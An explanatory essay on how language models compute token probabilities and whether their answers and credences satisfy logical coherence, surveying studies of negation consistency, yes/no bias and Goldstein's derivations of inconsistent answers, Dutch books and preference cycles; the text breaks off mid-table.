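# Language models' logical inconsistencies, their token probabilities, and tests of rationality

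## What does a language model assign probabilities to, and what would make it coherent?

A language model is a computer system that takes in text and computes how likely each possible next word is. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on large language models, which are neural networks with up to trillions of adjustable numbers that engineers tune on very large collections of text. These models' answers are often right but sometimes contradict each other. For example, a model may answer "yes" when a user asks whether a claim is true, and "yes" again in a new conversation when the user asks whether the same claim is false.

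Philosophers and decision theorists call this a failure of coherence, the agreement that a rational agent's beliefs and preferences should have with one another. Some hold that a system needs a minimum of coherence to have beliefs or desires at all. Goldstein argues in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* that the way language models produce answers guarantees incoherence. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) argue in *Are Language Models Rational?* that norms of coherence apply to some language models but not others. Both arguments depend on what a model assigns probabilities to.

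### From a text to the next token

A language model works with tokens, which *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines as words or parts of words. English tokens match words fairly closely, but words in other languages are split more. For example, a 12-word German title in the textbook becomes 27 tokens. A model's vocabulary holds between ten thousand and a few hundred thousand tokens, and at each step the model gives every one of them a probability.

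*The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) describes how a language model computes token probabilities. The network condenses the text so far into a single vector, a list of a few thousand numbers. Each token in the vocabulary also has a vector. The model multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the products to get a raw score for that token, called its logit. Logits can be any real numbers, including negative ones. The softmax step turns them into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

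P(token) = exp(logit of the token) ÷ sum of exp(logit) over all tokens

In Goldstein's example, a model gives "dull" a probability of .4, "fascinating" .3 and "irrelevant" .3 after the words "long explanations of AI are". Logits of 0.288, 0 and 0 would produce these probabilities, since their exponentials are about 1.333, 1 and 1, and dividing each by the total of 3.333 gives .4, .3 and .3. Adding 5 to all three logits would not change the probabilities. Because the last step divides by the total, the probabilities would sum to one even if the network had random weights and produced gibberish.

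A decoding method then picks a token using these probabilities. Greedy decoding outputs the most probable one, here "dull". Sampling draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, so it picks "dull" four times in ten. A temperature setting, T, adjusts the draw by dividing every logit by T before the softmax. At T = 0.5 the three probabilities become about .47, .26 and .26; at T = 2 they flatten to about .37, .32 and .32. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes two common restrictions on sampling. Top-k keeps only the k most probable tokens, and top-p keeps the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability exceeds p. Both then rescale the remaining probabilities to sum to one. The chosen token is added to the text, and the computation runs again for the next one.

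### What training does to the numbers

During pretraining, the first stage of training, the network processes existing text and receives a penalty at each position equal to minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. If the next word was "dull", a probability of .4 gives a penalty of 0.92 and a probability of .3 gives 1.20. Training adjusts the weights to lower the average penalty. The result is a base model, whose probabilities estimate how texts of that kind continue. Aboulalaâ concludes that a high probability means "typical, not correct", since no term in the objective refers to the world.

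Chatbots go through a second stage of training, which Millière and Buckner (2026) describe in *The Philosophy of Language Models*. Developers train the base model further on examples of prompts and good responses, and then on human rankings of its responses, to produce a post-trained model. A probability of .4 for "dull" is then no longer an estimate of how often that word follows in ordinary text, because training has shifted the probabilities towards responses that earned higher rewards. Hofweber and colleagues point out that raters can reward truthfulness, among other things. The post-trained model still uses a softmax, so it computes probabilities in the same way as the base model.

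Millière and Buckner also warn against what they call the redescription fallacy, the inference that a system trained to predict tokens does nothing else. A network's training objective does not fully describe what the network ends up computing. Aboulalaâ's point about the objective is therefore correct, but it does not settle whether a trained model keeps track of what is true. It does mean that nobody can assume a model does this from its probabilities alone.

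### Coherence over strings

Over texts, a language model's probabilities are as coherent as anyone could ask. The probability of a whole string of tokens follows from the chain rule:

P(t₁, t₂, …, tₙ) = P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × … × P(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

where the bar means "given". Jurafsky and Martin illustrate next-word prediction with the words "so long and thanks for", after which their model gives "all" a probability of .44. If "all" comes next, "the" has .77, "your" .17, "our" .04 and "of" .02. The continuation "all the" therefore has a probability of .44 × .77, or about .339. The other three come to .075, .018 and .009, and the four together make .44 again. Splitting an event into its parts has neither created nor destroyed any probability. *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (2026) uses the term prefix probability for figures like that .44: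 the chance that a string drawn from the model begins in the given way.

The one technical exception is a model whose next-token probabilities sum to one at every step but whose finite strings have a total probability below one, because some runs never stop. Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2022) construct an example with two symbols in *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models*. At the start and after each *a*, the model adds an *a* with probability 0.7, adds a *b* with probability 0.2, and ends the string with probability 0.1. After a *b*, the string can never end. The finite strings therefore have a total probability of 0.1 ÷ (1 − 0.7), or one third, and endless strings have the rest. Du and colleagues prove that this never happens with models built on the transformer, the network design that nearly all current language models use. So when a chatbot contradicts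 itself, the problem is not that its probabilities over texts fail to add up to one.

### Why this guarantees nothing about propositions

A proposition is what a sentence claims, and it can be true or false. "Is A true?" and "Is A false?" concern the same proposition, but they are different texts, and the network computes a separate distribution after each. Suppose it gives "yes" .7 and "no" .3 after both questions. These numbers would be incoherent as degrees of belief, because they make A both probably true and probably false. They are still coherent as probabilities of texts, since each distribution sums to one and the chain rule holds. Many collections of human writing contain one document in which "yes" follows the first question and another in which "yes" follows the second.

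Dixon (2026) makes the same separation with a medical example in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*. "Urgent review" and "immediate escalation" express the same judgement about a patient. A model might give them probabilities of .45 and .15 under one wording of the prompt, and .20 and .40 under another wording with the same information. The most probable phrase changes, but the total for the shared meaning stays at .60. Mathematically, the total could also have dropped to .35.

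The name for the missing agreement is semantic coherence: the token probabilities that a model gives after different questions agree in the way the meanings of those questions require. Goldstein's basic case is negation. The probability of "yes" after "Is A true?" should equal the probability of "no" after "Is A not true?". He also gives a case with "and": if "yes" has .8 for A and .8 for B, it cannot have 1 for "A and B", because a conjunction is never more probable than either of its parts. (Real models also put some probability on replies such as "Your question is strange", which one has to set aside before comparing.)

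If such links exist in a model, it must have learned them. There is some reason to expect learning to help, because one set of weights computes every distribution. Aboulalaâ also explains that texts with similar continuations end up with similar vectors inside the network, so what the model learns from one carries over to others. How far this goes is an empirical question. Dixon tested two models, using a calibrated procedure to convert phrase probabilities into probabilities of states of the world. The results were largely stable when he paraphrased the evidence, but they changed when he reordered it. Goldstein cites a plainer failure, the "reversal curse", in which a model trained on a sentence saying that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman to travel to space could not answer who the first woman to travel to space was. He adds that the effect was much weaker in GPT-4 than in GPT-3.

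### Four things a test can examine

A model asked "Will the bridge reopen in June?" might give "yes" a probability of .5, "no" .3, and everything else .2. This token distribution is the model's most direct output, and researchers can read it if the provider makes it available. Hofweber and colleagues use the probabilities of "yes" and "no" to compute an assent-based credence, a proposed measure of how strongly the model believes the proposition.

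The answer picked from the distribution, which is all most users see, is distinct from the distribution itself. Greedy decoding outputs "yes" here, and would also output "yes" if the probability of "yes" were .99.

A researcher can also ask the model for a number, and it may write "70%". This stated probability is itself text, so it has its own token probability. The model might have given "70%" a probability of .35 and "60%" a probability of .25. Dixon cautions against assuming that a stated figure equals the probability of the corresponding phrase, since the figure may reflect rounding or habits of following instructions. Hofweber and colleagues draw a parallel distinction for people, between believing something with a credence (degree of belief) of 99% and believing that its chance is 99%.

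All of these come from vectors that the network computes on the way to its output. Several research groups have trained classifiers that take such a vector for a sentence and return a probability that the sentence is true. Goldstein notes that this probability can differ from what the model outputs, so for the bridge a classifier might return .9. The same question has then produced .5, "yes", 70% and .9, and no rule of arithmetic connects any of them to the others. A contradiction among a model's picked answers therefore does not imply one among its token probabilities, much less among its internal representations.

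### What coherence requires

A set of plain claims is logically consistent if all of them could be true together. The set "A" and "not A" is therefore inconsistent, and so is the set "not A", "not B" and "A or B".

The probability axioms set a stricter standard for credences and stated probabilities. No probability is negative, the set of all possible outcomes has probability 1, and if two events cannot both happen, the probability that one or the other happens is the sum of their probabilities. It follows that the probabilities of A and not A sum to 1. Probabilism is the view that a rational agent's credences should satisfy these axioms.

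An agent whose probabilities break the rules of probability can be open to a Dutch book, which is a set of bets that are each acceptable at the agent's own prices but together lose money whatever happens. Suppose someone will pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, and 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it stays dry. They will buy both for $1.20 and collect exactly $1, losing 20 cents whatever the weather.

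The central requirement for preferences is transitivity, which means that an agent who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. If the agent instead prefers C to A, a series of trades called a money pump can exploit the cycle. Starting with C, the agent pays a cent to swap it for B, another to swap B for A, and a third to swap A for C, and ends up with C again but three cents poorer. Goldstein argues that language models are vulnerable to both kinds of exploitation.

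Someone can meet all of these requirements and still have false beliefs. For example, a person who is certain that Paris is in Spain, and reasons correctly from that belief, meets them all.

### Two explanations of a contradiction

A model's answers may conflict because of how they are selected from its token probabilities. Suppose "yes" has a probability of .7 after "Is A true?" and .3 after "Is A false?", and "no" has the remaining probability in each case. These token probabilities are consistent with each other, and greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, gives the consistent answers "yes" and then "no". Sampling each answer once, in separate conversations, gives "yes" to both questions 21% of the time and "no" to both another 21%, so the answers contradict each other 42% of the time. Greedy decoding can also produce inconsistent answers from semantically coherent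 token probabilities, as Goldstein shows by constructing cases with "or" and with choices among three options.

The token probabilities may also be inconsistent before a decoding method selects an answer. Suppose a model assigns .7 to "yes" and .3 to "no" both when asked whether a statement is true and when asked whether it is false. Greedy decoding picks the most probable token, so it answers "yes" to both questions and contradicts itself every time. Sampling the two answers independently gives a contradiction, either two yeses or two noes, in an average of 58 pairs out of 100.

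A single contradictory pair of answers is consistent with either explanation, and under sampling even the rates, 42% and 58%, are fairly close. Telling the explanations apart requires the token probabilities, or enough repeated draws on each question to estimate them. Goldstein's argument is about the picking. He assumes semantic coherence as part of the ideal and derives inconsistent answers from it. Only measurement can show whether actual models come close enough to that ideal for the picking to be the problem, or whether their token probabilities already conflict.

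## Can token probabilities be read as degrees of belief, and are those coherent?

Researchers have to convert token probabilities into credences in propositions before they can check them against the probability axioms. Hofweber and colleagues use a conversion they call the Minimal Assent Connection, which produces the assent-based credence.

### From "yes" to a credence

The simplest version uses only the probability of "yes", with cr(p) standing for the model's credence in a proposition p:

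cr(p) = P("yes" | "Is it the case that p?")

The model from the earlier example gives "yes" .50 and "no" .30 when asked whether the bridge will reopen in June. Suppose that other ways of agreeing, such as "indeed", total .06, and other ways of disagreeing, such as "never", total .02. The remaining .12 goes to replies that avoid the question, such as "I can't predict roadworks". The formula gives a credence of .50, which is too low because "indeed" also expresses agreement.

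Hofweber and colleagues therefore add up the probabilities of all assent sequences, meaning all replies that affirm p:

as(p) = sum of P(s | "Is it the case that p?") over every assent sequence s

This gives .56. An assent sequence can be several tokens long, like "I couldn't agree more", and the chain rule then gives its probability. The list should not contain both "yes" and "yes, indeed", because the probability of "yes" already covers every reply that begins with it.

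The figure of .56 is still too low, since the .12 for evasive replies lowers it just as much as extra probability for "no" would. The final version adds up the dissent sequences in the same way to get ds(p), which is .32 here, and ignores everything else:

cr(p) = as(p) ÷ (as(p) + ds(p))

The model's credence that the bridge will reopen is .56 ÷ .88, or about .64. Counting only the words "yes" and "no" gives .50 ÷ .80, or .625. Hofweber and colleagues call this shortcut the Yes-No approximation, and the measurements below use versions of it.

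They exclude replies such as "I am quite sure that p" from the list of assent sequences. A believer should use such a phrase only if its credence in p is high, and whether a model does so is worth testing. That test would be partly circular if the phrase helped to define the credence.

The formula does not guarantee that the credences are coherent. Suppose the same model is asked "Is it the case that the bridge will not reopen in June?" and gives .42 to assent, .38 to dissent and .20 to evasion. Its credence in the negation is .42 ÷ .80, or about .53, so the two credences sum to about 1.16 rather than 1. If the model bought a $1 bet on each proposition at these prices, it would pay about $1.16 for two bets that together return exactly $1. Credences can also sum to less than 1, as .20 and .50 do.

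Hofweber and colleagues deliberately leave room for such failures. They think a rational believer assents to not-p as strongly as it dissents from p, so that as(not-p) = ds(p), but they do not build this into the definition because a believer can be irrational. The equation is also stricter than the requirement that the credences sum to 1. Suppose a model gives .60 to assent and .30 to dissent for p, and .20 to assent and .40 to dissent for not-p. Its credences in p and not-p are two thirds and one third, which is coherent, yet as(not-p) is .20 and ds(p) is .30. This mismatch arises only because the model gives more evasive replies to the negated question, so checking whether the two credences sum to 1 is the fairer test.

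### What the formula picks up besides belief

Dividing by as(p) + ds(p) removes evasive replies, but it also hides how probable they were. A model that assigns .002 to "yes", .001 to "no", and nearly all the rest to a refusal gets the same credence of two thirds as a model that assigns .60 to "yes" and .30 to "no". Researchers can guard against this by recording the total probability of the replies they counted.

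A general bias towards "yes" does more damage to coherence. Suppose a model's underlying credence in p is .7, but training has doubled the odds of "yes" (its probability divided by that of "no") on every yes/no question. For p, the odds rise from 7/3 to 14/3, which gives a credence of .82. For not-p, they rise from 3/7 to 6/7, which gives .46. These credences sum to about 1.3, whereas the underlying ones sum to 1. If training had halved the odds of "yes" instead, the credences would be .54 and .18, which sum to about .7.

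A fixed lean of this kind is easy to remove. Dividing the odds for p by the odds for not-p and taking the square root gives 7/3 again, whatever the lean was. However, this calculation produces credences that sum to 1 from any pair of numbers, so that sum is no evidence that the model was coherent apart from the lean. Testing coherence requires a further check, such as whether the corrected credences in three exclusive options also sum to 1.

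The wording of the question can matter in less regular ways. If a model has learned to lie, its replies will differ from what it believes. Hofweber and colleagues say their definition covers only revealed belief, meaning belief that shows in answers, and would not work for such a model.

### Tests with negation and three options

Applying the formula requires access to a model's token probabilities. These are always available for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and all the yes/no token probabilities reported here come from such models.

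The most careful measurement is in *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026), which tested Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model released in August 2026, on 160 items. Each item has three possible labels, exactly one of which applies. In 100 items, the model judges whether a premise makes a hypothesis definitely true ("entailment"), definitely false ("contradiction") or neither ("neutral"). In the other 60, it judges whether passages from a medical paper support answering the paper's research question "yes", support answering "no", or leave the answer uncertain.

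Li and colleagues asked ten questions about each item. For each of the three labels, they asked whether it applies, whether it does not apply, and whether one of the other two applies. The tenth question asked which label applies. Probability theory constrains the ten answers even if nobody knows the right label. For instance, the probabilities that a label applies and that it does not must sum to 1, and so must the probabilities of the three labels.

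They got probabilities from Qwen3.8-27B in two ways. For the first-token readout, they told the model to reply with one word and divided the probability of "yes" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no", as in the Yes-No approximation. For stated probabilities, they asked the model to write out a probability for each answer. For comparison, they also tested Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe that returns a probability instead of text. Jev's architecture is not public, so its figures may not be token probabilities.

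| 480 pairs of "the label is X" and "the label is not X" | Qwen3.8-27B, first token | Qwen3.8-27B, stated | Jev |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance of the sum from 1 | 0.293 | 0.122 | 0.064 |
| Average of the sum minus 1 | −0.264 | +0.054 | +0.054 |
| Pairs with "no" more likely for both | 196 | 10 | 1 |
| Pairs with "yes" more likely for both | 4 | 47 | 31 |

Qwen3.8-27B's token probabilities are far from coherent on this test. On the items about premises and hypotheses, it gave an average probability of 0.11 to the claim that "entailment" is the right label and 0.42 to the negation of that claim. These should sum to 1, but they sum to 0.53. In 196 pairs, the model gave "no" a higher probability than "yes" for both the statement and its negation. Greedy decoding would therefore reject both, because the token probabilities already conflict.

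Li and colleagues checked several less interesting explanations. Evasive replies were not the cause, since "yes" and "no" together had a median probability of 0.968, and dropping the readouts where they had less than 0.8 hardly changed the result. Another possibility was that the model misread double negatives such as "not contradiction". But when they removed the two labels that denote falsity, the average violation rose from 0.293 to 0.385. Nor was the model only incoherent when it was unsure. Its violations averaged 0.272 where its answer to "is the label X?" was most confident and 0.296 where it was least confident. (Jev's fell from 0.142 to 0.018 as its answers became more confident.)

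A second test is whether the probabilities for the three labels sum to 1, as coherence requires. Qwen3.8-27B's first-token probabilities summed to 0.71 on average, and to less than 1 on 132 of the 160 items. Jev's summed to 1.14 on average, and to more than 1 on 159 items. Coherent answers must average one third per label, but Jev's averaged 0.380. The sum over labels includes this excess of 0.047 three times, which is why Jev does worse on this test than on negation.

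A tendency to answer "no" would explain much of what Qwen3.8-27B does. It would lower both probabilities in a negation pair and all three in a set of labels. It would also usually lower the higher probability more, and the model's probabilities were indeed further below the coherent average for statements of the form "not X" (by 0.169) than for statements of the form "X" (by 0.095). But a uniform tendency is unlikely to explain everything, because the average violation was 0.477 for "entailment" and only about 0.11 for "contradiction".

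A correction for leaning needs a further check, and the question about which label applies provides one. Its three probabilities come from a single distribution, so they sum to 1. Li and colleagues rescaled the three separate yes/no probabilities to sum to 1 as well, then compared the two sets. Rescaling reduced the average difference per label from 0.131 to 0.085, so scale explained some of the disagreement, but most of it remained. For Jev, rescaling did not reduce the difference (0.091 before and 0.096 after).

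The stated probabilities err in the opposite direction from the first-token ones, although both come from the same weights and the same questions. Li and colleagues conclude that the incoherence comes partly from how one reads the model. This counts against treating either number as the model's credence. It does not excuse the incoherence of the token probabilities, because a decoding method still uses them to pick a one-word answer.

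The study covers only one language model, with its reasoning mode switched off, and Li and colleagues expect that larger models or reasoning modes may do better. They also used only one wording for each form of question. Qwen3.8-27B's probabilities differed by 0.106 on average between two descriptions of the same event, "not X" and "either Y or Z", even though this comparison involves no negation pair. Part of the 0.293 may therefore reflect sensitivity to wording in general. *Beyond Calibration* also notes that coherence guarantees little. A system that always answers one third to "is it X?" and two thirds to "is it not X?" or "is it Y or Z?" passes every test but gives the user no information.

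Researchers can also test relations other than negation and exclusive labels. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026) presents a framework for scoring a model's probabilities against logical constraints that connect several predictions.

### When a sum below 1 is correct

Mohammad and Hasan (2026), in *Coherence Under Commitment*, also query small open-weight models about a claim and its negation, but they ask whether each one follows from a set of premises. Here p(φ) is the probability of "yes", as a share of "yes" and "no", after the question whether the claim φ follows. Their measure of incoherence is

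violation = max(0, p(φ) + p(not-φ) − 1)

so only a sum above 1 counts. Suppose the premises are that every duck in the park has a ring and that Maria's bird has a ring. It does not follow that her bird is a duck, and it does not follow that it isn't. "No" is the right answer to both questions, and the ideal sum is 0. A sum above 1 is a fault because consistent premises cannot imply both a claim and its negation. The two questions are not each other's negations, unlike those of Li and colleagues. The negation of "φ follows" is "φ does not follow", and those two would have to sum to 1.

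The models had between 1.1 billion and 8 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), and the test used 204 examples from FOLIO, a set of logic problems in English.

| Model | Average p(φ) + p(not-φ) | Average violation | Examples with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 1.698 | 0.698 | 100% |
| Phi-2 | 1.164 | 0.195 | 78.9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.674 | 0.166 | 46.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.529 | 0.131 | 36.7% |
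| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.115 | 0.025 | 6.4% |

TinyLlama gave "yes" an average probability of about 0.85 whatever the question was, so in every example it affirmed that contradictory conclusions follow. Qwen2.5-3B looks almost perfectly coherent, but only because it gave "no" nearly all the probability nearly every time. Mohammad and Hasan call this abstention. The term is misleading, because each probability is a share split between "yes" and "no", so a low sum for the two "yes" answers means the model firmly answered "no" to both questions. Their underlying complaint is still right, because Qwen2.5-3B's answers amounted to "neither follows" in more than nine out of ten examples, including those where the claim or its negation did follow.

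They also report that models that commit more contradict themselves more. Much of this trade-off comes from the definitions, since they measure commitment by the sum itself and violation by how far the sum exceeds 1. A model could commit fully when it should, without any violation, by giving 1 to every conclusion that follows and 0 to every other, but none of the models came close to doing so.

The figures they report for Llama-3.2-1B cannot all be right: an average sum of 0.841, an average violation of 0.284, and violations in 82.1% of examples. If 82.1% of the sums exceed 1, and the excess averages 0.284 over all examples, the average sum must be at least 1.105. The rows in the table pass this check, but the error is a reason to treat the exact numbers with some care.

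### Leaning towards "yes" or "no"

Larger models also lean in opposite directions, as TinyLlama and Qwen2.5-3B do. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026) tests 29 models on 14,320 short prompts. Each prompt asks whether a conclusion follows from statements with words like "probably", "might" or "must". For example, if someone will probably be at a party, they might be there, but it is not certain that they will. The prompts also vary the question form, so the right answer for the same inference is "yes" to "Is it true that…?" and "no" to "Is it false that…?", or the reverse.

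Hasan and colleagues measure bias as a model's accuracy on questions where "yes" is right minus its accuracy on questions where "no" is right. A model that always says "yes" scores +1, and one that always says "no" scores −1. Fifteen models leaned towards "yes" and fourteen towards "no", from +0.84 for Qwen3-0.6B to −0.66 for the smallest Gemma 4 model. Leading companies' models leaned less: +0.10 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, −0.25 for Claude Opus 4.7 and −0.34 for GPT-5.4-mini. Only 9 of the 29 models beat the 50% accuracy expected from coin flips on whichever answer they handled worse. Only 10 did so on questions without negation, so the leans do not depend on models being confused by negatives.

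These results come from answers at temperature 0, not from token probabilities, but at temperature 0 a model outputs its most probable token. So if its first token is "yes" both after "Is it true that A?" and after "Is it false that A?", then "yes" was more probable than "no" each time. The two assent-based credences must therefore sum to more than 1, though we can't tell from the answers how much more.

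Some of the largest effects may be due to ambiguous wording. Accuracy was 52.3% when the question used "incorrect" or "invalid" and 33.6% when it used "not correct" or "not valid". Claude Opus 4.7 answered "yes" to 10% of the questions with the first wording and 66% of those with the second. "Is it not correct that A?" is ambiguous in English. Many people would answer "yes" to mean that A is correct, as Hasan and colleagues acknowledge, and a model trained on what people write may well do the same. The model would then have misunderstood the question, and its credence in A could be the same under both wordings. This ambiguity does not explain Li and colleagues' result, because they asked "Is it true that the label is not X?"

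Developers may be able to correct a model's bias toward certain answers if that bias is stable. Hasan and colleagues cite earlier work that estimates the bias from an input without content, then divides the model's answer probabilities by that estimate. This raised accuracy considerably. Their results suggest that one correction per model would not be enough, because the share of "yes" answers also changes with the form of the question.

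### Other signs of disagreement

Two further studies test token probabilities for inconsistency without asking yes/no questions. In *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2025) use the fact that the probability of a text does not depend on the order in which its words are considered. Suppose the first word of a two-word text is "red" with probability .02, and "wine" follows "red" with probability .10. "Red wine" then has probability .02 × .10 = .002. Starting from the second word must give the same result, so if that word is "wine" with probability .004, the probability that "red" came before it must be .002 / .004 = .5. Luo and colleagues prove that this equality holds for texts of any length and any fixed reordering.

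Luo and colleagues then trained 27 GPT-2-style models on twenty years of neuroscience papers. Some read the text forwards, some backwards and some in a fixed scrambled order. If all of them had learned the true distribution, they would have predicted any given text equally well. The forward and backward models came close, with a correlation of 0.995 between their scores, but the forward models were slightly and consistently better, and the gap grew with model size. Models that read scrambled text did much worse. Luo and colleagues trace the differences to the attention mechanism, which sets how much weight each earlier token gets and favours certain positions in the text.

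This is weaker evidence of incoherence than it may seem, because each comparison is between separately trained models, and two models can disagree without either being incoherent. A single forward model still assigns each text one probability, and the chance that "red" came before "wine" follows from those probabilities, even if computing it for long texts is impractical. The experiment does show that a network's design affects which probabilities it learns from the same data. This makes it less safe to assume that training will make a model's answers to differently worded questions consistent.

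Shi, Hauer and colleagues (2026), in *Word Surprisal Correlates with Sentential Contradiction in LLMs*, tested whether a model gives low probability to words that contradict what came before. They measured surprisal, the negative logarithm of a word's probability, which is higher for less likely words. In their example, the surprisal of "Valletta" in "The capital of Malta is Valletta" is 0.16. After "Since the capital of Malta is Brasília, therefore", it rises to 12.8. The model's probabilities follow the false premise, as consistency requires.

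Shi and colleagues classified a sentence as contradicting its premise if the average surprisal of its content words exceeded a threshold. With four open-weight models of 3 to 4 billion parameters, this was right 83% to 100% of the time on simple facts such as capitals. Much of that success reflects the models' knowledge of the facts, because the method also worked well on them without the premise. On everyday sentence pairs written by people, accuracy was only 62% to 64%, where guessing would give 50%. On short statements about who is in which room, it was 54% to 73%.

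The failures are more informative than the averages. For Llama-3.2-3B, "kitchen" was still one of the least surprising words in "John is in the kitchen" when that sentence followed "John is not in the kitchen". The word was also unsurprising after "John is in the bedroom. John is in the", yet the model correctly identified the contradiction when Shi and colleagues asked it directly about these two sentences. The probability of a word in running text partly reflects which words tend to occur together and which have just appeared, so the model's answer to a yes/no question can draw on information that the word's probability does not reveal.

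### How much coherence is left

Goldstein's argument assumes that a model's token probabilities are semantically coherent and that picking tokens from them loses that coherence. No language model in these yes/no tests fits that description, apart from trivial cases like Qwen2.5-3B, which was coherent because it said "no" to almost everything. In 200 of the 480 negation pairs, Qwen3.8-27B's token probabilities favoured the same answer to a statement and its negation. Changing the decoding method could not make those probabilities favour consistent answers.

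Consistent answers don't prove that the probabilities are coherent either. Li and colleagues found that the sum differed from 1 by more than 0.1 in 66.5% of the pairs, or about 319. Even if these included all 200 pairs with contradictory answers, there would be at least 119 pairs in which Qwen3.8-27B's most probable answers were consistent but its probabilities were incoherent.

The token-level evidence comes from open-weight models with at most 27 billion parameters that had to answer immediately. Hasan and colleagues report only the answers for Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4-mini. Those answers lean in ways that a coherent and competent model's would not, but they cannot show how far apart the underlying probabilities were.

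## How can coherent token probabilities give inconsistent answers?

Even a model that passed every test in the last section could contradict itself. Goldstein assumes that a model's token probabilities are semantically coherent, meaning that the model spreads its probability over the possible states of the world, and the probability of every answer follows from that one distribution. From this he derives four failures, in claims, stated probabilities, bets and preferences. In each case, the model answers the questions in separate conversations, without access to its earlier answers. If the derivations are sound, making a model's token probabilities coherent would not be enough to make its answers consistent.

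### Three answers that cannot all be true

The simplest case needs two claims, A and B, that cannot both be true. Suppose the Reds and the Blues have played a football match. A is the claim that the Reds won, and B that the Blues won. The model gives each a probability of .4, which leaves .2 for a draw. Semantic coherence then requires the probability of "yes" after "Is A or B true?" to be .4 + .4 = .8.

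| Question | "yes" | "no" | Greedy answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is A true? | .4 | .6 | no |
| Is B true? | .4 | .6 | no |
| Is A or B true? | .8 | .2 | yes |

Suppose a model has a credence of .4 that the Reds won, .4 that the Blues won, and .8 that one of them did. These credences obey the probability axioms, but with greedy decoding the model denies that the Reds won, denies that the Blues won, and affirms that one of them did.

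Sampling also gives inconsistent answers to these three questions, though less often than greedy decoding. If the model samples each answer once, the three answers fit a Reds win with probability .4 × .6 × .8 = .192, a Blues win with the same probability, and a draw with probability .6 × .6 × .2 = .072, so they are consistent about 46% of the time. Goldstein writes that sampling makes a model even less coherent, which is true in the sense that a sampling model can also give two different answers to the same question.

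Someone who only wants to get as many answers right as possible, on average, should accept the inconsistency. "No, no, yes" gets exactly two of the three questions right whatever happened in the match, because only the first answer is wrong if the Reds won, only the second if the Blues won, and only the third if it was a draw. The consistent answers "yes, no, yes" would all be right with probability .4, but otherwise only one of them would be, for an average of 1.8.

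When exactly one of a set of possibilities must be true, the greedy answers are inconsistent if every possibility has less than half the probability, because the model answers "no" to all of them. If one possibility has more than half, the greedy answer to every yes/no question agrees with it, so the answers are consistent.

A model can be in the second situation even if it is confident about each matter. Mandelkern and Dorst (2022), in *Assertion is Weak*, imagine a gala with 98 guests who have all accepted, each with an independent 99% chance of coming. The chance that they all come is 0.99^98, or about 37%. A semantically coherent model with these probabilities would answer "yes" about each guest and "no" when asked whether all 98 will come.

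### Stated probabilities that do not add up

The problem can still arise when the model is asked for a probability, because a decoding method also picks the text of that answer, even though an unsure model no longer has to choose between "yes" and "no". In Goldstein's next example, the model is asked how likely A is on a scale from 0% to 100%, and it divides its token probability among three hypotheses about the right figures.

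| | Weight | A | B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis 1 | .4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| Hypothesis 2 | .3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Hypothesis 3 | .3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |
| Greedy answer | | 30% | 40% | 30% |

Each hypothesis is coherent, because its figures for A and B add up to its figure for "A or B". The three hypotheses give three different answers for A and for B, so hypothesis 1's answer is the most probable in each case, with a token probability of .4. For "A or B", hypotheses 2 and 3 both give 30%, so that answer has a token probability of .6, compared with .4 for hypothesis 1's answer of 70%. The model therefore states 30% for A, 40% for B and 30% for "A or B", which makes B alone more likely than "A or B".

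If the model samples its three answers instead, they add up correctly only when it draws 30, 40 and 70; 10, 20 and 30; or 20, 10 and 30. That happens about 17% of the time.

Goldstein notes in a footnote that for greedy decoding to produce this result, the most likely hypothesis must have less than half the probability, and the others must assign different probabilities to A and to B but the same probability to "A or B". If they assign different probabilities to "A or B", a different question can still produce a contradiction. Suppose hypothesis 2 gave 10% for A, 25% for B and 35% for "A or B". The greedy answers would then be 30%, 40% and 70%, which add up. But if asked whether the probability of "A or B" is either 30% or 35%, the model would answer "yes", because those two figures have a combined probability of .6.

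This explanation requires a model to be uncertain about likelihoods in the way it is uncertain about facts, which is Goldstein's second main assumption. If one hypothesis had more than half the probability, every greedy answer would come from that hypothesis, so the answers would be coherent.

### A certain loss

Goldstein next turns the stated probabilities into prices. In the prompt, the model is in a casino with $1,000, and a bet on a claim pays $100 if the claim is true and nothing otherwise. The model must name the price at which it would be equally willing to buy or sell the bet. Goldstein supposes that the token probabilities of the prices match those in the last example, so greedy decoding gives $30 for A, $40 for B and $30 for "A or B".

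The casino sells the model the bets on A and B for $70 in total and buys the bet on "A or B" from it for $30. The model is $40 down before anyone knows the outcome.

| Outcome | Cost of the three deals | Bet on A | Bet on B | Bet on "A or B" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A is true | −$40 | +$100 | 0 | −$100 | −$40 |
| B is true | −$40 | 0 | +$100 | −$100 | −$40 |
| Neither is true | −$40 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −$40 |

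This is a Dutch book. The bets on A and B together pay the same as the bet on "A or B", so the model has paid $70 for something it sold for $30. The casino only has to compare the prices, and needs no more information about A or B than the model has.

### A cycle of preferences

In the last derivation, Goldstein imagines prompting the model to say which of two actions it would prefer to perform, with the pair drawn from three actions, A, B and C. He supposes that the model's token probabilities reflect uncertainty about how to rank the three. Four rankings have nonzero probability, and the probability of picking A over B is the sum of the probabilities of the rankings that put A above B.

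| Ranking, best first | Probability | A over B | B over C | C over A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | .4 | .4 | .4 | 0 |
| B, C, A | .2 | 0 | .2 | .2 |
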